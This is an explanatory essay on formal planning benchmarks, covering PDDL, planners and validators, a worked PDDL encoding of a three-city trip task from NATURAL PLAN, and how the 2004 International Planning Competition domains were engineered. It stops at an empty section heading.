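# Why Formal Planning Benchmarks Need Expert Encoding, and What Natural-Language Planning Benchmarks Change

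## Planning tasks, the language PDDL and the planning competition

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions, such as a delivery van's route or a robot arm's movements, that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. The field goes back to the 1960s, and its researchers have mostly tested their programs on tasks written in a formal language rather than in English. In June 2024, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *NATURAL PLAN* that the main issue with existing planning benchmarks is that they are not in natural language and hence "need experts to handcraft the domains and problems". Their footnotes cite the competitions of ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, and the numeric tracks of the 2023 competition. They offered instead 3,600 tasks in ordinary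 English about trips, meetings and calendars.

Zheng and colleagues make the objection in one sentence of their survey of related work and do not argue for it further. They use "hence" to link a complaint about notation to a complaint about labour, which implies that the notation is why benchmarks need experts. If benchmarks need experts only because few people can write the notation, then using English removes the need. But the experts may also be doing something else, such as settling exactly which actions are possible and what each one changes. In that case, somebody has to do the same for an English benchmark, or it stays undone. Deciding between these readings requires some knowledge of what a planning task is.

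### The classical planning model

Classical planning, the basic form of the subject, assumes that the starting state is fully known, every action has exactly one outcome, and actions take no time. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), which urges language-model researchers to adopt the planning field's methods, defines a classical planning task as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f, c⟩. Blocksworld, the field's standard toy example, illustrates the parts. In one such task, there are four blocks, A, B, C and D, on a table. An arm can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, and put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. At the start, D is on A and B is on C. The goal is for A to be on B and B on C.

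- S is a finite set of states. Here a state is one way of arranging the four blocks into towers, and there are 73 of them.
- s₀ is the initial state: D on A, B on C, with A and C on the table.
- S_G is the set of goal states. The goal does not mention D, so three states qualify: the tower A-B-C with D beside it, on top of it or underneath it.
- A is the set of actions, and A(s) is the subset applicable in state s. In the initial state there are four applicable actions, since D can go to the table or onto B, and B can go to the table or onto D.
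- f is the transition function. Given an action and a state, it yields the next state.
- c gives each action a cost that is zero or more. Here every move costs 1.

A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from s₀ to a state in S_G. Moving D to the table and then A onto B is a plan of cost 2. No plan has a lower cost, because D is in the way of A at the start.

Blocksworld tasks can also be solved without search, by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. In this example that takes four moves, two of which take B off C and put it back again. The method solves every Blocksworld task with at most two moves per block, so finding *some* plan is easy. Finding a *cheapest* plan is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues point out, which means that the known exact methods can take time exponential in the number of blocks. Planning researchers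 therefore distinguish several problems. In cost-optimal planning only a cheapest plan counts. In satisficing planning any plan will do, though cheaper ones are better, and in agile planning only the speed of finding a plan matters. A program's score on one of these problems is weak evidence of how well it would do on the others. For planning tasks in general, even finding any plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

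A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) is a related type of task in which the solver must choose a value for each variable from a set of possible values so that a list of conditions all hold. Sudoku is a CSP, and so is finding an hour when five colleagues are all free. The solver can choose the values in any order because its choices don't change the world, whereas in Blocksworld, block A cannot move until block D has. One can encode a Sudoku as a planning task, but Katz and colleagues advise comparing methods for such puzzles against constraint solvers, because planners are not built for them.

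### PDDL: one domain, many problems

Listing all the states works for four blocks, but ten blocks have about 59 million states, so people usually describe a state by the facts that hold in it and an action by the facts it needs and changes. The first widely used language of this kind was STRIPS, from 1971, in which an action only makes simple facts true or false. Other languages followed, and planning programs became hard to compare because they read different ones. To solve this problem, a committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale University designed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for the first planning competition in 1998. It has been the standard ever since.

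A PDDL encoding has two parts. The *domain* holds what is common to all tasks of a kind: the types of object, the predicates (the sorts of fact that can be true or false) and the actions. One of the actions in a Blocksworld domain might look like this, with question marks for variables:

```
(:action move-to-table
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?y)
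               (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

The precondition requires block x to be on block y with nothing on top of x. Afterwards x is on the table, y has nothing on it, and x is no longer on y. Facts not listed in the effect stay the same.

The *problem*, also called an instance, names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. For the four blocks above:

```
(define (problem four-blocks)
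  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c d)
  (:init (on d a) (on-table a) (clear d)
         (on b c) (on-table c) (clear b))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

A second task with forty blocks would need a new problem but no change to the domain. According to the Google DeepMind group, experts have to handcraft these "domains and problems."

The original manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), describes the language as a notation for the "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they do. It deliberately leaves out advice about which action to try when. Most planners of the time needed such advice, and the committee admitted that the result had an "almost perverse aura of neutrality". This neutrality helped in comparing planners, because a task that came with hints for one program would have been useless for ranking it against another.

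PDDL was also larger than any one program could handle, so each domain lists the language features it requires, and a planner can reject a domain whose features it lacks. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it. This effect depends on the state at the time, so a planner limited to STRIPS cannot represent it directly. Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it. The briefcase example also declares the predicate `in` with two arguments but always uses it with one, an error that a program that checks its input strictly would reject.

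### Planners and validators

A planner takes a domain and a problem and returns a plan. Under the rules of the 2026 International Planning Competition for numeric planning, the program receives the names of a domain file, a problem file and an output file, and it writes the plan to the output file as a list of actions, one per line. The program contains nothing specific to blocks or briefcases. Most commonly, a planner searches forward from the initial state, guided by a heuristic, which estimates how far each state is from the goal. The planner works out this heuristic from the encoding. The algorithm A* always expands the state with the lowest sum g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, any plan A* finds has the lowest possible cost. But A* spends much of its effort ruling out better plans, so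 it is a poor choice for satisficing planning, which doesn't require an optimal plan.

A plan validator takes a domain, a problem and a proposed plan, and checks whether the plan is valid. The best known is VAL. A validator starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, checking that each action's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. After the last action, it checks that the goal is met. If a plan for the four-block task began by moving A onto B, the validator would stop at that action, because D is still on A.

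Checking a plan in this way is quick, even when finding one was very slow. The check does not depend on how the plan was found, so two quite different plans for the same problem can both pass. The validator does not establish that a plan is the lowest-cost one, which would require showing that no plan of lower cost exists, a PSPACE-complete problem. The planning competition's cost-optimal track relies on the entrants' guarantees of optimality and disqualifies a planner that returns a plan that turns out not to be optimal.

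### The International Planning Competition

The International Planning Competition (IPC) began in June 1998 with five planners, at a forerunner of ICAPS in Pittsburgh. *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* (McDermott, 2000) reports that all five worked within STRIPS or slight extensions of it, and that an attempt to find domains for other forms of planning failed for technical and organisational reasons. Further editions followed in 2000, 2002, 2004, 2006, 2008, 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2023. Entrants submit their programs, and the organisers run them on the same hardware, with the same time and memory limits, on domains the entrants have not seen. Researchers therefore have to write new domains for each edition.

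The competition has broadened considerably. Classical planning now has separate optimal, satisficing and agile tracks. The 2023 competition also had tracks for planners that learn, planning with chance outcomes, planning with numbers such as fuel levels, and hierarchical planning, where the planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones (ICAPS, *The International Planning Competition 2023*).

The competition had no 2025 edition. The latest took place in 2026, and ICAPS scheduled a session for the results at its Dublin conference on 1 July. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* confirms that the numeric tracks used new benchmarks. The International Epistemic Planning Competition invited entries for a first track on epistemic planning, in which actions can change what the agents know as well as the state of the world. PDDL cannot express this, so the organisers designed another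 formal language, EPDDL, and supplied a validator. The call for that track also asked researchers to propose domains, so the practice that Zheng and colleagues criticised was still in full use two years later.

It has survived partly because formal benchmarks remain usable for a long time. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023 and ran them all on 42 past IPC domains, after enlarging the instances to make them hard for modern programs. They measured coverage, the number of instances a planner solves within set limits, here thirty minutes and 4 GiB of memory. The best of the 1998 planners solved 42 instances. Fast Forward, from 2000, solved 537, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. Some of the old programs needed repairs before they would compile, and some needed a preprocessor to remove newer PDDL constructs,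 but after that a planner from 1998 could attempt a domain from 2018 without anyone having to describe the task again.

### Language models as test-takers

All of this requires an entrant that can read PDDL. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can also take the task in English. A user can write that D is on A and B is on C, that the model may move one free block at a time, and that A should end up on B and B on C. This takes no PDDL file, so someone who has never heard of PDDL can write the request. But the user in this example hasn't specified whether a block may go on the table, so the model has to fill in that rule.

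Planning algorithms have traditionally been at least *sound*, meaning that any plan they return is correct, barring bugs, although some fail to find a plan where one exists. Language models don't have this guarantee and can return a fluent list of moves that includes an impossible one. Katz and colleagues therefore want every language-model planner paired with a validator, which needs a formal domain and problem to check plans against.

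Researchers have tested language models on PDDL itself, on English that a program generates from PDDL, and on tasks that exist only in English, such as those in NATURAL PLAN. Zheng and colleagues also criticised the generated English, writing that it often consists of templates and that the scenarios are not practical. Katz and colleagues agree that language models hold great promise for natural-language interfaces and for tasks where the difficulty is writing the planning model, but they oppose relaxing the standards of planning research for such settings. They argue that a task without definite states, actions and goals falls outside standard planning until somebody formalises it, and that the right step is to find a well-defined version in which an answer can be checked.

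## What an expert must decide to encode one problem in PDDL

One NATURAL PLAN task is to plan a fourteen-day trip to three European cities. The traveller wants to spend six days in Florence, five in Barcelona and five in Helsinki, and to meet a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14. The traveller will take only direct flights, which the prompt lists between Barcelona and Florence and between Helsinki and Barcelona. Anyone who has planned a holiday can understand this request. A PDDL version takes some forty lines, most of them easy to write once the encoder has settled several questions left open in the English.

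### Counting the days

The three stays add up to sixteen days, but the trip lasts fourteen. The prompt does not explain the difference. In the solution that Zheng and colleagues print, the traveller is in Helsinki from day 1 to day 5, flies to Barcelona on day 5, stays there until day 9, flies to Florence on day 9 and stays until day 14. Day 5 therefore counts as the last day in Helsinki and also as the first in Barcelona. For n cities with stays of s₁ to sₙ days, the rule is

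total days = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − (n − 1)

because each of the n − 1 flights makes one day count twice. Here that gives 16 − 2 = 14. Another trip in the same paper has three days in Dubrovnik, four in Berlin and three in Munich, and lasts eight days, which is 10 − 2. An encoder can thus work the rule out from the totals, although language models sometimes miss it.

If the encoder instead assumes that a traveller who leaves Helsinki on day 5 begins the Barcelona stay on day 6, the trip needs sixteen days, and no order of the cities fits into fourteen. A planner would correctly report that the encoded task has no solution, even though the actual trip has one.

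The condition about the friend is also ambiguous. "Between day 9 and day 14" can mean that the traveller must be in Florence on all of those days or on at least one of them. Under the first reading, the six-day stay must run from day 9 to day 14, while under the second it can begin on any day from 4 to 9. Both readings give the same itinerary here, but the expert has to pick one before writing the facts.

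### The trip in PDDL

The domain below uses the first reading of the friend's visit and the shared flight day. It needs only STRIPS and types. The types prevent the planner from using a city where a day is required.

```
(define (domain trip)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types city day)
  (:predicates (at-home) (in ?c - city) (today ?d - day)
               (unvisited ?c - city) (visited ?c - city)
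               (direct ?a ?b - city)
               (span ?c - city ?from ?to - day))
  (:action start
    :parameters (?c - city)
    :precondition (at-home)
    :effect (and (in ?c) (not (at-home))))
  (:action stay
    :parameters (?c - city ?from ?to - day)
    :precondition (and (in ?c) (unvisited ?c)
                       (today ?from) (span ?c ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (visited ?c) (not (unvisited ?c))
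                 (today ?to) (not (today ?from))))
  (:action fly
    :parameters (?a ?b - city)
    :precondition (and (in ?a) (visited ?a)
                       (unvisited ?b) (direct ?a ?b))
    :effect (and (in ?b) (not (in ?a)))))
```

STRIPS has no arithmetic, so a planner cannot work out from "five days" that a stay begun on day 5 ends on day 9. The encoder does the sums beforehand and lists every permitted stay as a `span` fact in the problem:

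```
(define (problem three-cities)
  (:domain trip)
  (:objects helsinki barcelona florence - city
            d1 d2 d3 d4 d5 d6 d7
            d8 d9 d10 d11 d12 d13 d14 - day)
  (:init (at-home) (today d1)
         (unvisited helsinki) (unvisited barcelona)
         (unvisited florence)
         (direct barcelona florence) (direct florence barcelona)
         (direct helsinki barcelona) (direct barcelona helsinki)
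         (span helsinki d1 d5)   ; and so on, to d10 d14
         (span barcelona d1 d5)  ; and so on, to d10 d14
         (span florence d9 d14))
  (:goal (and (visited helsinki) (visited barcelona)
              (visited florence))))
```

The full encoding has ten `span` facts each for Helsinki and Barcelona, but only one for Florence because of the friend constraint. Florence would have six under the looser reading of the window, and nine without the friend constraint.

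Several decisions are easy to overlook in the finished text. The prompt gives no home city, so `start` lets the trip begin anywhere. The action `fly` does not change the date, which is how the encoding expresses the shared flight day. Each pair of cities appears twice under `direct`, since flights presumably run both ways. An encoder who copied the two pairs only in the prompt's order would still get the right plan here, because the traveller happens to fly in those directions, and the mistake would show up only in some other trip.

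The condition `(unvisited ?b)` in `fly` prevents a detour. Without it, the traveller could start in Barcelona, fly to Helsinki on day 5, fly back to Barcelona on day 9 and continue to Florence the same day. All of those flights exist, but day 9 would also count for Barcelona, making six days there instead of five.

The encoding could also fail on one-day stays, though this trip has none. For a one-day stay, `?from` and `?to` would be the same day, and according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, some planners only try actions whose arguments all differ. Such a planner would never find a trip with a one-day stay. Zheng and colleagues drew the length of each stay from two to seven days, so the encoding is safe for their tasks, but anyone reusing it for one-day stays would have to change it.

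### Checking the answer by hand

The task is small enough to solve on paper. Florence must begin on day 9. Starting from day 1, the traveller reaches day 9 after exactly two five-day stays, so Florence comes last. That leaves two orders. Barcelona, Helsinki, Florence needs a flight from Helsinki to Florence, which is not on the list. Helsinki, Barcelona, Florence uses only listed flights. The encoding therefore has a single plan, of six actions:

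```
(start helsinki)
(stay helsinki d1 d5)
(fly helsinki barcelona)
(stay barcelona d5 d9)
(fly barcelona florence)
(stay florence d9 d14)
```

Without the friend's window, Florence can begin on any day from 1 to 9, and only the flights limit the order. Both flights go to or from Barcelona, so Barcelona has to come in the middle. The traveller can now also make the trip in reverse, with Florence from day 1 to 6, Barcelona from day 6 to 10, and Helsinki from day 10 to 14. Even the looser reading of the friend's window would rule out this reverse trip, because the traveller leaves Florence on day 6, three days before the window opens.

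### A plan with a flight that does not exist

Suppose the encoder omits `(direct ?a ?b)` from the precondition of `fly`. The file is still valid PDDL, and the four `direct` facts are still in the problem, but no action uses them. A planner can now return Barcelona, Helsinki, Florence, with a flight from Helsinki to Florence on day 9. GPT-4o proposed this order of cities when Zheng and colleagues gave it the task.

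A validator would accept the plan, which visits all three cities. At the step from Helsinki to Florence, it would confirm that the traveller is in Helsinki, has finished the stay there and has not yet been to Florence. The validator checks the plan only against the domain and problem. It has no access to an airline timetable, so it cannot check whether the domain and problem match the real world.

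*Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) calls a domain *accurate* if everything it asserts holds in the application it describes. It calls a domain *complete*, for a given problem, if every plan the domain allows is an acceptable solution in the application and every acceptable solution is a plan the domain allows. The version without `direct` is incomplete because it allows an impossible trip, and the version in which the traveller arrives a day later is incomplete because it excludes the only good trip. The second error is easier to notice, because the encoder will look for the cause when a planner finds no plan for a task that should have one, whereas a wrong plan can look reasonable.

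McCluskey and colleagues would test accuracy by replacing each action's variables with actual objects, translating the preconditions and effects back into statements about the application, and asking whether the action would really be possible and have those effects. `fly` has six pairs of different cities to check, and a person who consulted the list of flights would find the error at Helsinki and Florence. But the procedure stays informal as long as the requirements are informal. A prompt in English is an informal requirement, so someone who understands the trip has to do the comparison.

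Missing conditions seem to be common. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), a paper about language models that write PDDL, reports that when an encoding allows an invalid plan, the actions involved typically lack preconditions or effects.

### What to leave out

The trip encoding contains no prices, departure times or hotel rooms, and it needs none, because Zheng and colleagues had already reduced travel to cities, days and connections in their prompt. An expert who starts from a real activity has to make that reduction first. Knowledge engineering is the work of collecting what people know about an activity, putting it into a formal language, testing the result and keeping it up to date.

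*Knowledge Engineering Techniques for Automated Planning* (Shah, 2014) describes encoding the management of road accidents in Yorkshire as a planning domain. Shah consulted stakeholders and accident-management manuals, listed possible actions and kept only some of them for each version of the domain. In the resulting domain, a police car has to confirm an accident before an ambulance crew gives first aid, loads the victim and drives to a hospital. Confirming an accident takes a fixed time, however confusing the scene. A planner can only use what the domain includes, so even a better planner could not allow for a difficult scene until somebody changed the domain.

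Experts also depart from a specification on purpose, to help the planner. *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, a 2017 tutorial by Chrpa and Vallati, gives an example from the 2016 International Competition on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling, in which teams encode given scenarios. In one scenario, a hero crossing a dungeon dies on entering a monster's room without a sword or on trying to leave a room whose trap is still active. The teams split the hero's move into one action for a hero with a sword, who may not enter rooms with traps, and one for a hero without a sword, who may not enter rooms with monsters. The hero then cannot die, so the planner avoids many dead ends and searches faster, but the domain no longer describes the specified game. Chrpa and Vallati note that non-experts may find such a domain hard to understand, and they ask how easily anyone could adapt it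 if the dungeon's rules changed. They would prefer to keep the plain description separate from advice to the planner, which is close to the neutrality that PDDL's designers wanted in 1998.

### What the language and the planners can handle

The list of `span` facts in the trip is a workaround for missing arithmetic. PDDL 2.1 added numeric quantities and actions with durations in 2002, and an encoder could use those instead, but fewer planners could then attempt the task. Chrpa and Vallati quote an anonymous reviewer's "law" that with every feature added to a domain, the number of planners able to solve or even read it falls exponentially. They advise using as few features as possible, ideally only STRIPS with types. *The Power of Modeling* (2011), a commentary by an entrant in the 2002 competition, argues that some of the new features were unnecessary because more robust domain modelling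 could achieve similar effects.

Following that advice has drawbacks when the activity itself is full of numbers. Espasa, Miguel and colleagues encoded Plotting, a puzzle video game from 1989, in *Challenges in Modelling and Solving Plotting with PDDL* (2023). The player shoots a coloured block into a grid of blocks. The block removes others of its own colour until it hits one of a different colour. It then takes that block's place, and that block returns to the player's hand. Blocks above a gap fall. The player wins by reducing the grid to a given number of blocks.

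When a block vanishes, an encoder needs to refer to the block in the neighbouring row, most naturally as "row + 1". PDDL 2.1 does not allow this because numbers cannot be arguments of predicates or actions. Espasa and colleagues therefore created objects to stand for the numbers and listed facts stating which number follows which, which is smaller, and how far apart two numbers are. A board of five rows and five columns needs 24 such facts. One change of colours that would take two lines in a language with functions and arithmetic takes eight in their encoding. The goal is for at most g blocks to remain, but PDDL as they used it cannot count cells. They therefore had to state that g different cells exist and that all other cells are empty, using a formula whose length grows with the square of g.

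Few planners could run the finished encoding. Nine of the best planners from the 2018 competition nominally supported the features it uses, but two of them crashed. The other seven all used the preprocessing program from the planner Fast Downward, so Espasa and colleagues tested only Fast Downward. It solved 78 of 522 instances, with an hour and 8 GB of memory for each. They also translated the game for general-purpose solvers, which solved between 488 and 510 instances.

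Fast Downward failed during *grounding*, when a planner replaces the variables of each action with all meaningful combinations of objects before it starts searching. In the trip, `stay` has 3 × 14 × 14 = 588 combinations of a city and two days, and only 21 of them match a `span` fact. In Plotting, the long conditions over rows, columns and colours made the intermediate results so large that 249 instances ran out of memory and 195 ran out of time. The low score is therefore due partly to PDDL itself and partly to how current planners work. The other solvers still needed an expert, since Espasa and colleagues say that modelling in constraint languages also takes significant human effort.

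### Equivalent encodings, different speeds

Two encodings can allow the same itineraries but suit planners differently. For example, the trip could be encoded with a separate action for each day. The encoder would then need a way to count the days spent in each city, and the plan would have sixteen actions instead of six. Experience with planners helps in choosing between such versions, because the English description doesn't favour either one.

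Even the order of the lines matters. Logically it makes no difference whether `fly` comes before or after `stay`, or which precondition stands first. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, count the possible orderings of a domain as

|P|! × |Ops|! × ∏ (|pre(o)|! × |eff(o)|!)

where P is the set of predicates, Ops is the set of actions, and the product runs over every action o with its preconditions and effects. The trip domain, with seven predicates and three actions, has about 1.7 billion orderings. A standard Blocksworld domain has about 1.7 trillion.

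Vallati and colleagues took 13 domains from the agile track of the 2014 competition, made 50 randomly ordered versions of each, and ran 12 planners on 20 problems per domain. The planner Probe solved 104 of the 260 problems with its best orderings and 67 with its worst. It ranked eighth by its median scores, but favourable orderings could have raised it to second place and unfavourable ones could have dropped it to eleventh. These extremes were picked separately for each domain, so an author who ignored the order would rarely help or hurt a planner this much. Results for planners built on Fast Downward hardly changed, possibly because it sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts. The researchers suspect that in the other planners the order decides ties. An algorithm such as A* often has several states with the same lowest g + h, and many programs take the first or the last.

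Encodings differ more when different people write them. Chrpa and Vallati report that at the 2016 knowledge engineering contest, the teams' PDDL for the same scenarios varied widely, and so did the planners' performance on it, even for toy-sized instances.

### Studies of people encoding domains

*Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning*, a 2013 paper by Shah, Chrpa and colleagues at the University of Huddersfield, addresses how much of this work depends on knowing the notation. It compares three methods of encoding three real activities: calibrating machine tools, managing road accidents and controlling urban traffic. In the first method, a PDDL expert wrote the domain in a text editor and tested it by running planners on small problems. In the second, the user drew diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation in software engineering, and a program called itSIMPLE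 translated them into PDDL. The third used GIPO, a tool with its own language, OCLh, in which the user first defines the states that each kind of object can be in. The group judged the methods by seven criteria: how well planners ran on the result, support for teamwork, ease of later changes, the experience required, speed of development, help with debugging, and documentation.

| | Text editor | itSIMPLE | GIPO |
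|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise required | PDDL | Software engineering, especially UML | Some knowledge of OCLh or the tool |
| First version | Quick, but needs much testing | Slower | Usually slowest, but close to final |
| Length of the result | Most compact | About 10% longer | About twice as long |
| Main way of finding bugs | Running planners | Mostly running planners | Automatic checks before any planner runs |

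Writing domains by hand was the method most prone to bugs, and the quality of the result depended entirely on the expert. Shah and colleagues found that the bugs often came from omitted constraints, like the missing flight condition. The experts repaired the domain by studying faulty plans and adding conditions to exclude them, so the finished domains were usually over-constrained. Planners often ran faster on domains from itSIMPLE, which the researchers attributed to those domains having fewer constraints.

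In Shah's thesis, the handwritten road-accident domain needed about ten rounds of testing with a planner before the planner produced simple plans that met the requirements. The GIPO version went through the tool's checks about five times, with repairs after each run, before it was tested with a planner. GIPO can detect an undeclared place name or an object in two incompatible states, so it could catch a `fly` action that left the traveller in both cities. But a consistency check alone would allow a flight from Helsinki to Florence, because that flight correctly leaves the traveller in one city.

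Neither tool removed the need for expertise. The itSIMPLE user still had to type preconditions and effects in a formal language that accompanies UML. Shah and colleagues observed that people from other fields usually lack the skills for any of the three methods, so they depend on a planning expert. That expert knows less about the activity than they do and will "introduce some noise in the encoding". Most of the study's findings are the judgements of the people who did the encoding, two of whom, Kitchin and McCluskey, had helped to develop GIPO. The researchers did not test how well a larger group of users would do.

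In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) did test outsiders, though on a narrower task. Eight people who had never used PDDL, but knew a programming language with similar brackets, watched a half-hour tutorial. A day later they had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line domain. They found 7.6 on average in plain text, and 10.3 when the editor coloured the correct PDDL. People can evidently learn some of the notation quickly, and simple software makes up for part of what they have not learned. However, the colours only show whether an expression is well formed, so they would not reveal that the trip domain was missing its flight condition.

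Experienced modellers have made little use of knowledge engineering tools. Most teams at the 2016 contest used none, and Chrpa and Vallati concluded from the contest that the field still lacked an agreed and usable notion of what makes a domain good.

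## How experts built the competition benchmarks

The trip in the previous section needed only one domain and one problem, but a planning competition needs several domains with many problems each. Its organisers have to prepare them for programs they have not yet seen. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2006) describe this work in detail for the fourth International Planning Competition, in 2004, in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*. They call it a "slow tedious interleaved process" of contacting the developers of applications, choosing domains, trying out versions of them and engineering encodings that planners could read.

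### Choosing the applications

Critics had long accused planning researchers of an obsession with toy examples. The usual way to make a benchmark was to invent a domain with some real scenario in mind. Hoffmann and colleagues instead started from possible applications of planning and simplified them until current planners could attempt them. By their count, earlier competitions had only three domains of this kind: Elevator in 2000, and Satellite and Rovers in 2002. For 2004 they adapted five applications:

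- *Airport*: directing airplanes on the ground between runways and parking positions.
- *Pipesworld*: moving oil products through a network of pipelines. The pipes are always full, so pumping a product in at one end pushes something else out at the other.
- *Promela*: finding out whether a set of communicating processes can reach a deadlock, in which none of them can continue. Promela is the input language of a program that checks such systems.
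- *PSR* (power supply restoration): opening and closing switches to resupply customers after a fault in an electricity network.
- *UMTS*: setting up several applications on a third-generation mobile phone in the shortest possible time.

For most of these domains, the team included a specialist. Frederico Liporace had worked on pipelines for several years, Roman Englert of Deutsche Telekom on mobile networks, and Sylvie Thiébaux on power restoration. This left the team less exposed to the problem Shah and colleagues observed, where a planning expert encodes an activity that other people understand better.

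The organisers wanted the benchmarks to be realistic, structurally diverse and accessible to many planners. Earlier sets had been narrow. Five of the seven domains in the first competition were variants of transport. In 2002, three of the six were transport variants and two others involved gathering data in space. A narrow set favours planners that happen to suit it, and Hoffmann's own earlier analyses suggested that heuristic planners owed much of their excellent performance to structural similarities between the standard benchmarks.

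The three aims conflict. Real activities involve time, quantities and complicated conditions, while most planners supported only simple languages. Few applications were publicly available, and their developers had to agree to their use, so the organisers could not freely choose a varied set. They considered adding a class of artificial domains, which would have made diversity easy to achieve, but decided against it, partly because the competition was already very large. The problems also had to be neither too easy nor too hard for the planners of 2004, because a problem solved by all entrants or none does not help rank them.

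### From Munich airport to PDDL

Airport kept more of the original task than the other new domains did. The team's contact, Wolfgang Hatzack, had written a doctoral thesis on ground traffic control and developed Astras, a simulator for training airport controllers. A controller has to keep airplanes from colliding and from entering the unsafe zone behind a large airplane with running engines. For the airport, the aim is to minimise the total time airplanes spend travelling on the ground.

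An airplane can stop anywhere on a real taxiway, but in 2004 a PDDL action could only move it from one named place to another. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore divided the airport into segments, allowed only one airplane in each, and measured safety distances in segments. They thought this lost little, because segments can differ in length and conflicting traffic is dense only near the parking positions.

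They considered the loss of the objective more serious. To add up travel times, a planner needs to know how long each airplane waits for others to pass, but waiting was not an action in the encoding, and PDDL had no way to read the current time. An explicit waiting action would have needed a duration, chosen either from infinitely many values or from a fixed list, which would have lost precision and multiplied the number of actions. The team considered adding a clock to PDDL, but the organising committee voted against it because it seemed of little use in other domains and problematic for planning algorithms. The team settled for minimising the last airplane's arrival time.

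This can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose three airplanes start at the same moment. In one plan, all three arrive after ten minutes. In another, two arrive after two minutes and the third after eleven. The second plan cuts the total travel time from thirty minutes to fifteen, but it ranks lower under the substitute objective. The effect on the competition was small, because only one of the 19 entrants could take account of objectives other than the built-in ones.

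The finished domain has five actions: pushing an airplane back from its parking position, starting its engines, moving it, parking it and letting it take off. The `move` action has six parameters, which are the airplane, its type, the segments it leaves and enters, and the direction it faces in each. Its precondition requires that no other airplane blocks the segment ahead and that the airplane, once there, will not block a segment another airplane occupies.

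### Rewriting the domains for simpler planners

Of the 19 planners, 11 could handle only STRIPS or slight extensions of it, so they could not handle the `move` action. It was written in ADL, a richer part of PDDL that allows "for all", "there exists", "or", "not" and conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds when the action takes place.

Previous organisers had accommodated such planners by deleting whatever the simpler language could not express. In the original Elevator domain, passengers get in and out by themselves whenever the lift stops at the right floor. In the STRIPS version, the planner controls when each passenger gets in or out, so a plan can leave someone standing in front of an open lift. Hoffmann and colleagues write that this version is only marginally similar to real elevator control.

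For 2004 they used *compilation*, which translates an encoding into a simpler language while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. One condition of `move` shows how this works:

```
(not (exists (?other - airplane)
       (and (not (= ?other ?a)) (blocked ?s2 ?other))))
```

The condition requires that no airplane other than the moving one, `?a`, blocks segment `?s2`. If there are two airplanes, P and Q, the compiler first replaces "there exists" with a list of them, and the condition becomes "P is the moving airplane or P does not block the segment, and Q is the moving airplane or Q does not block the segment". STRIPS has no "not", so the compiler adds a predicate `not-blocked` and changes every action so that it is true exactly when `blocked` is false. STRIPS has no "or" either, so each combination of alternatives needs its own copy of the action. With two alternatives per airplane,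 two airplanes need four copies, fifteen need 32,768, and n need 2ⁿ.

Filling in the parameters first avoids this problem. Once P is set to the moving airplane, the part about P is true, and the only remaining condition is that Q does not block the segment. However, each combination of values then needs a separate action. In Airport, software written for this domain filled in most of the parameters, which turned the five actions into as many as 1,408. Because the result depends on the airport's layout and the airplanes present, each problem also needed its own domain file, contrary to PDDL's principle of one domain for many problems. The STRIPS version still describes exactly the same traffic as the original.

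Conditional effects cause a similar explosion. In the PDDL manual's briefcase example, moving the briefcase also moves every object inside it. STRIPS needs a separate version of the action for each possible set of contents, so ten objects require 1,024 versions and twenty require about a million. Hoffmann and colleagues put the practical limit somewhere in this range. The alternative is to follow each move with artificial actions that update the objects one at a time. This keeps the encoding small but lengthens the plans, and a planner's heuristic is unlikely to account for the purpose of the extra actions. The team resorted to this method only once, for a version of the power network.

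The team also compiled away two other features. *Derived predicates* are facts that follow from other facts by a rule, such as which lines currently receive power. *Timed initial literals* are facts that change at known times, such as whether a landing airplane is blocking a runway. The compiled versions needed longer plans, and planners did much worse on them. To express the power network in plain STRIPS, the team had to work out beforehand how each setting of the switches affects the flow of power, and even then it could offer only small networks. In one, the goal had 9,216 alternatives.

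Planners also influenced the encoding of Pipesworld, where the natural action for pumping has four parameters for batches of oil. With n batches, the action has at least n⁴ variants, or 160,000 for twenty batches. Most planners had trouble grounding it, so the team split it into two actions with two batch parameters each. They also had to treat oil as indivisible batches and specify particular batches in the goal, rather than an amount as in a real order. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that these simplifications were so drastic that they could just as well have invented the domain. They also say that PSR, without its uncertainty and numerical objectives, is unsuitable for practical use, and that the Promela problems are toy examples from another field.

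They concluded that formulating an application in STRIPS "takes a huge amount of engineering expertise" unless one drops all the constraints. Much of that effort went into putting the application in a form that planners could accept. A benchmark in English would need no compilation, and its author could state the airport's real objective in one sentence. But the author would still have to define the unsafe zone behind each type of airplane, and anyone comparing two answers would need a way to calculate the waiting times.

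### Domains by hand, problems by program

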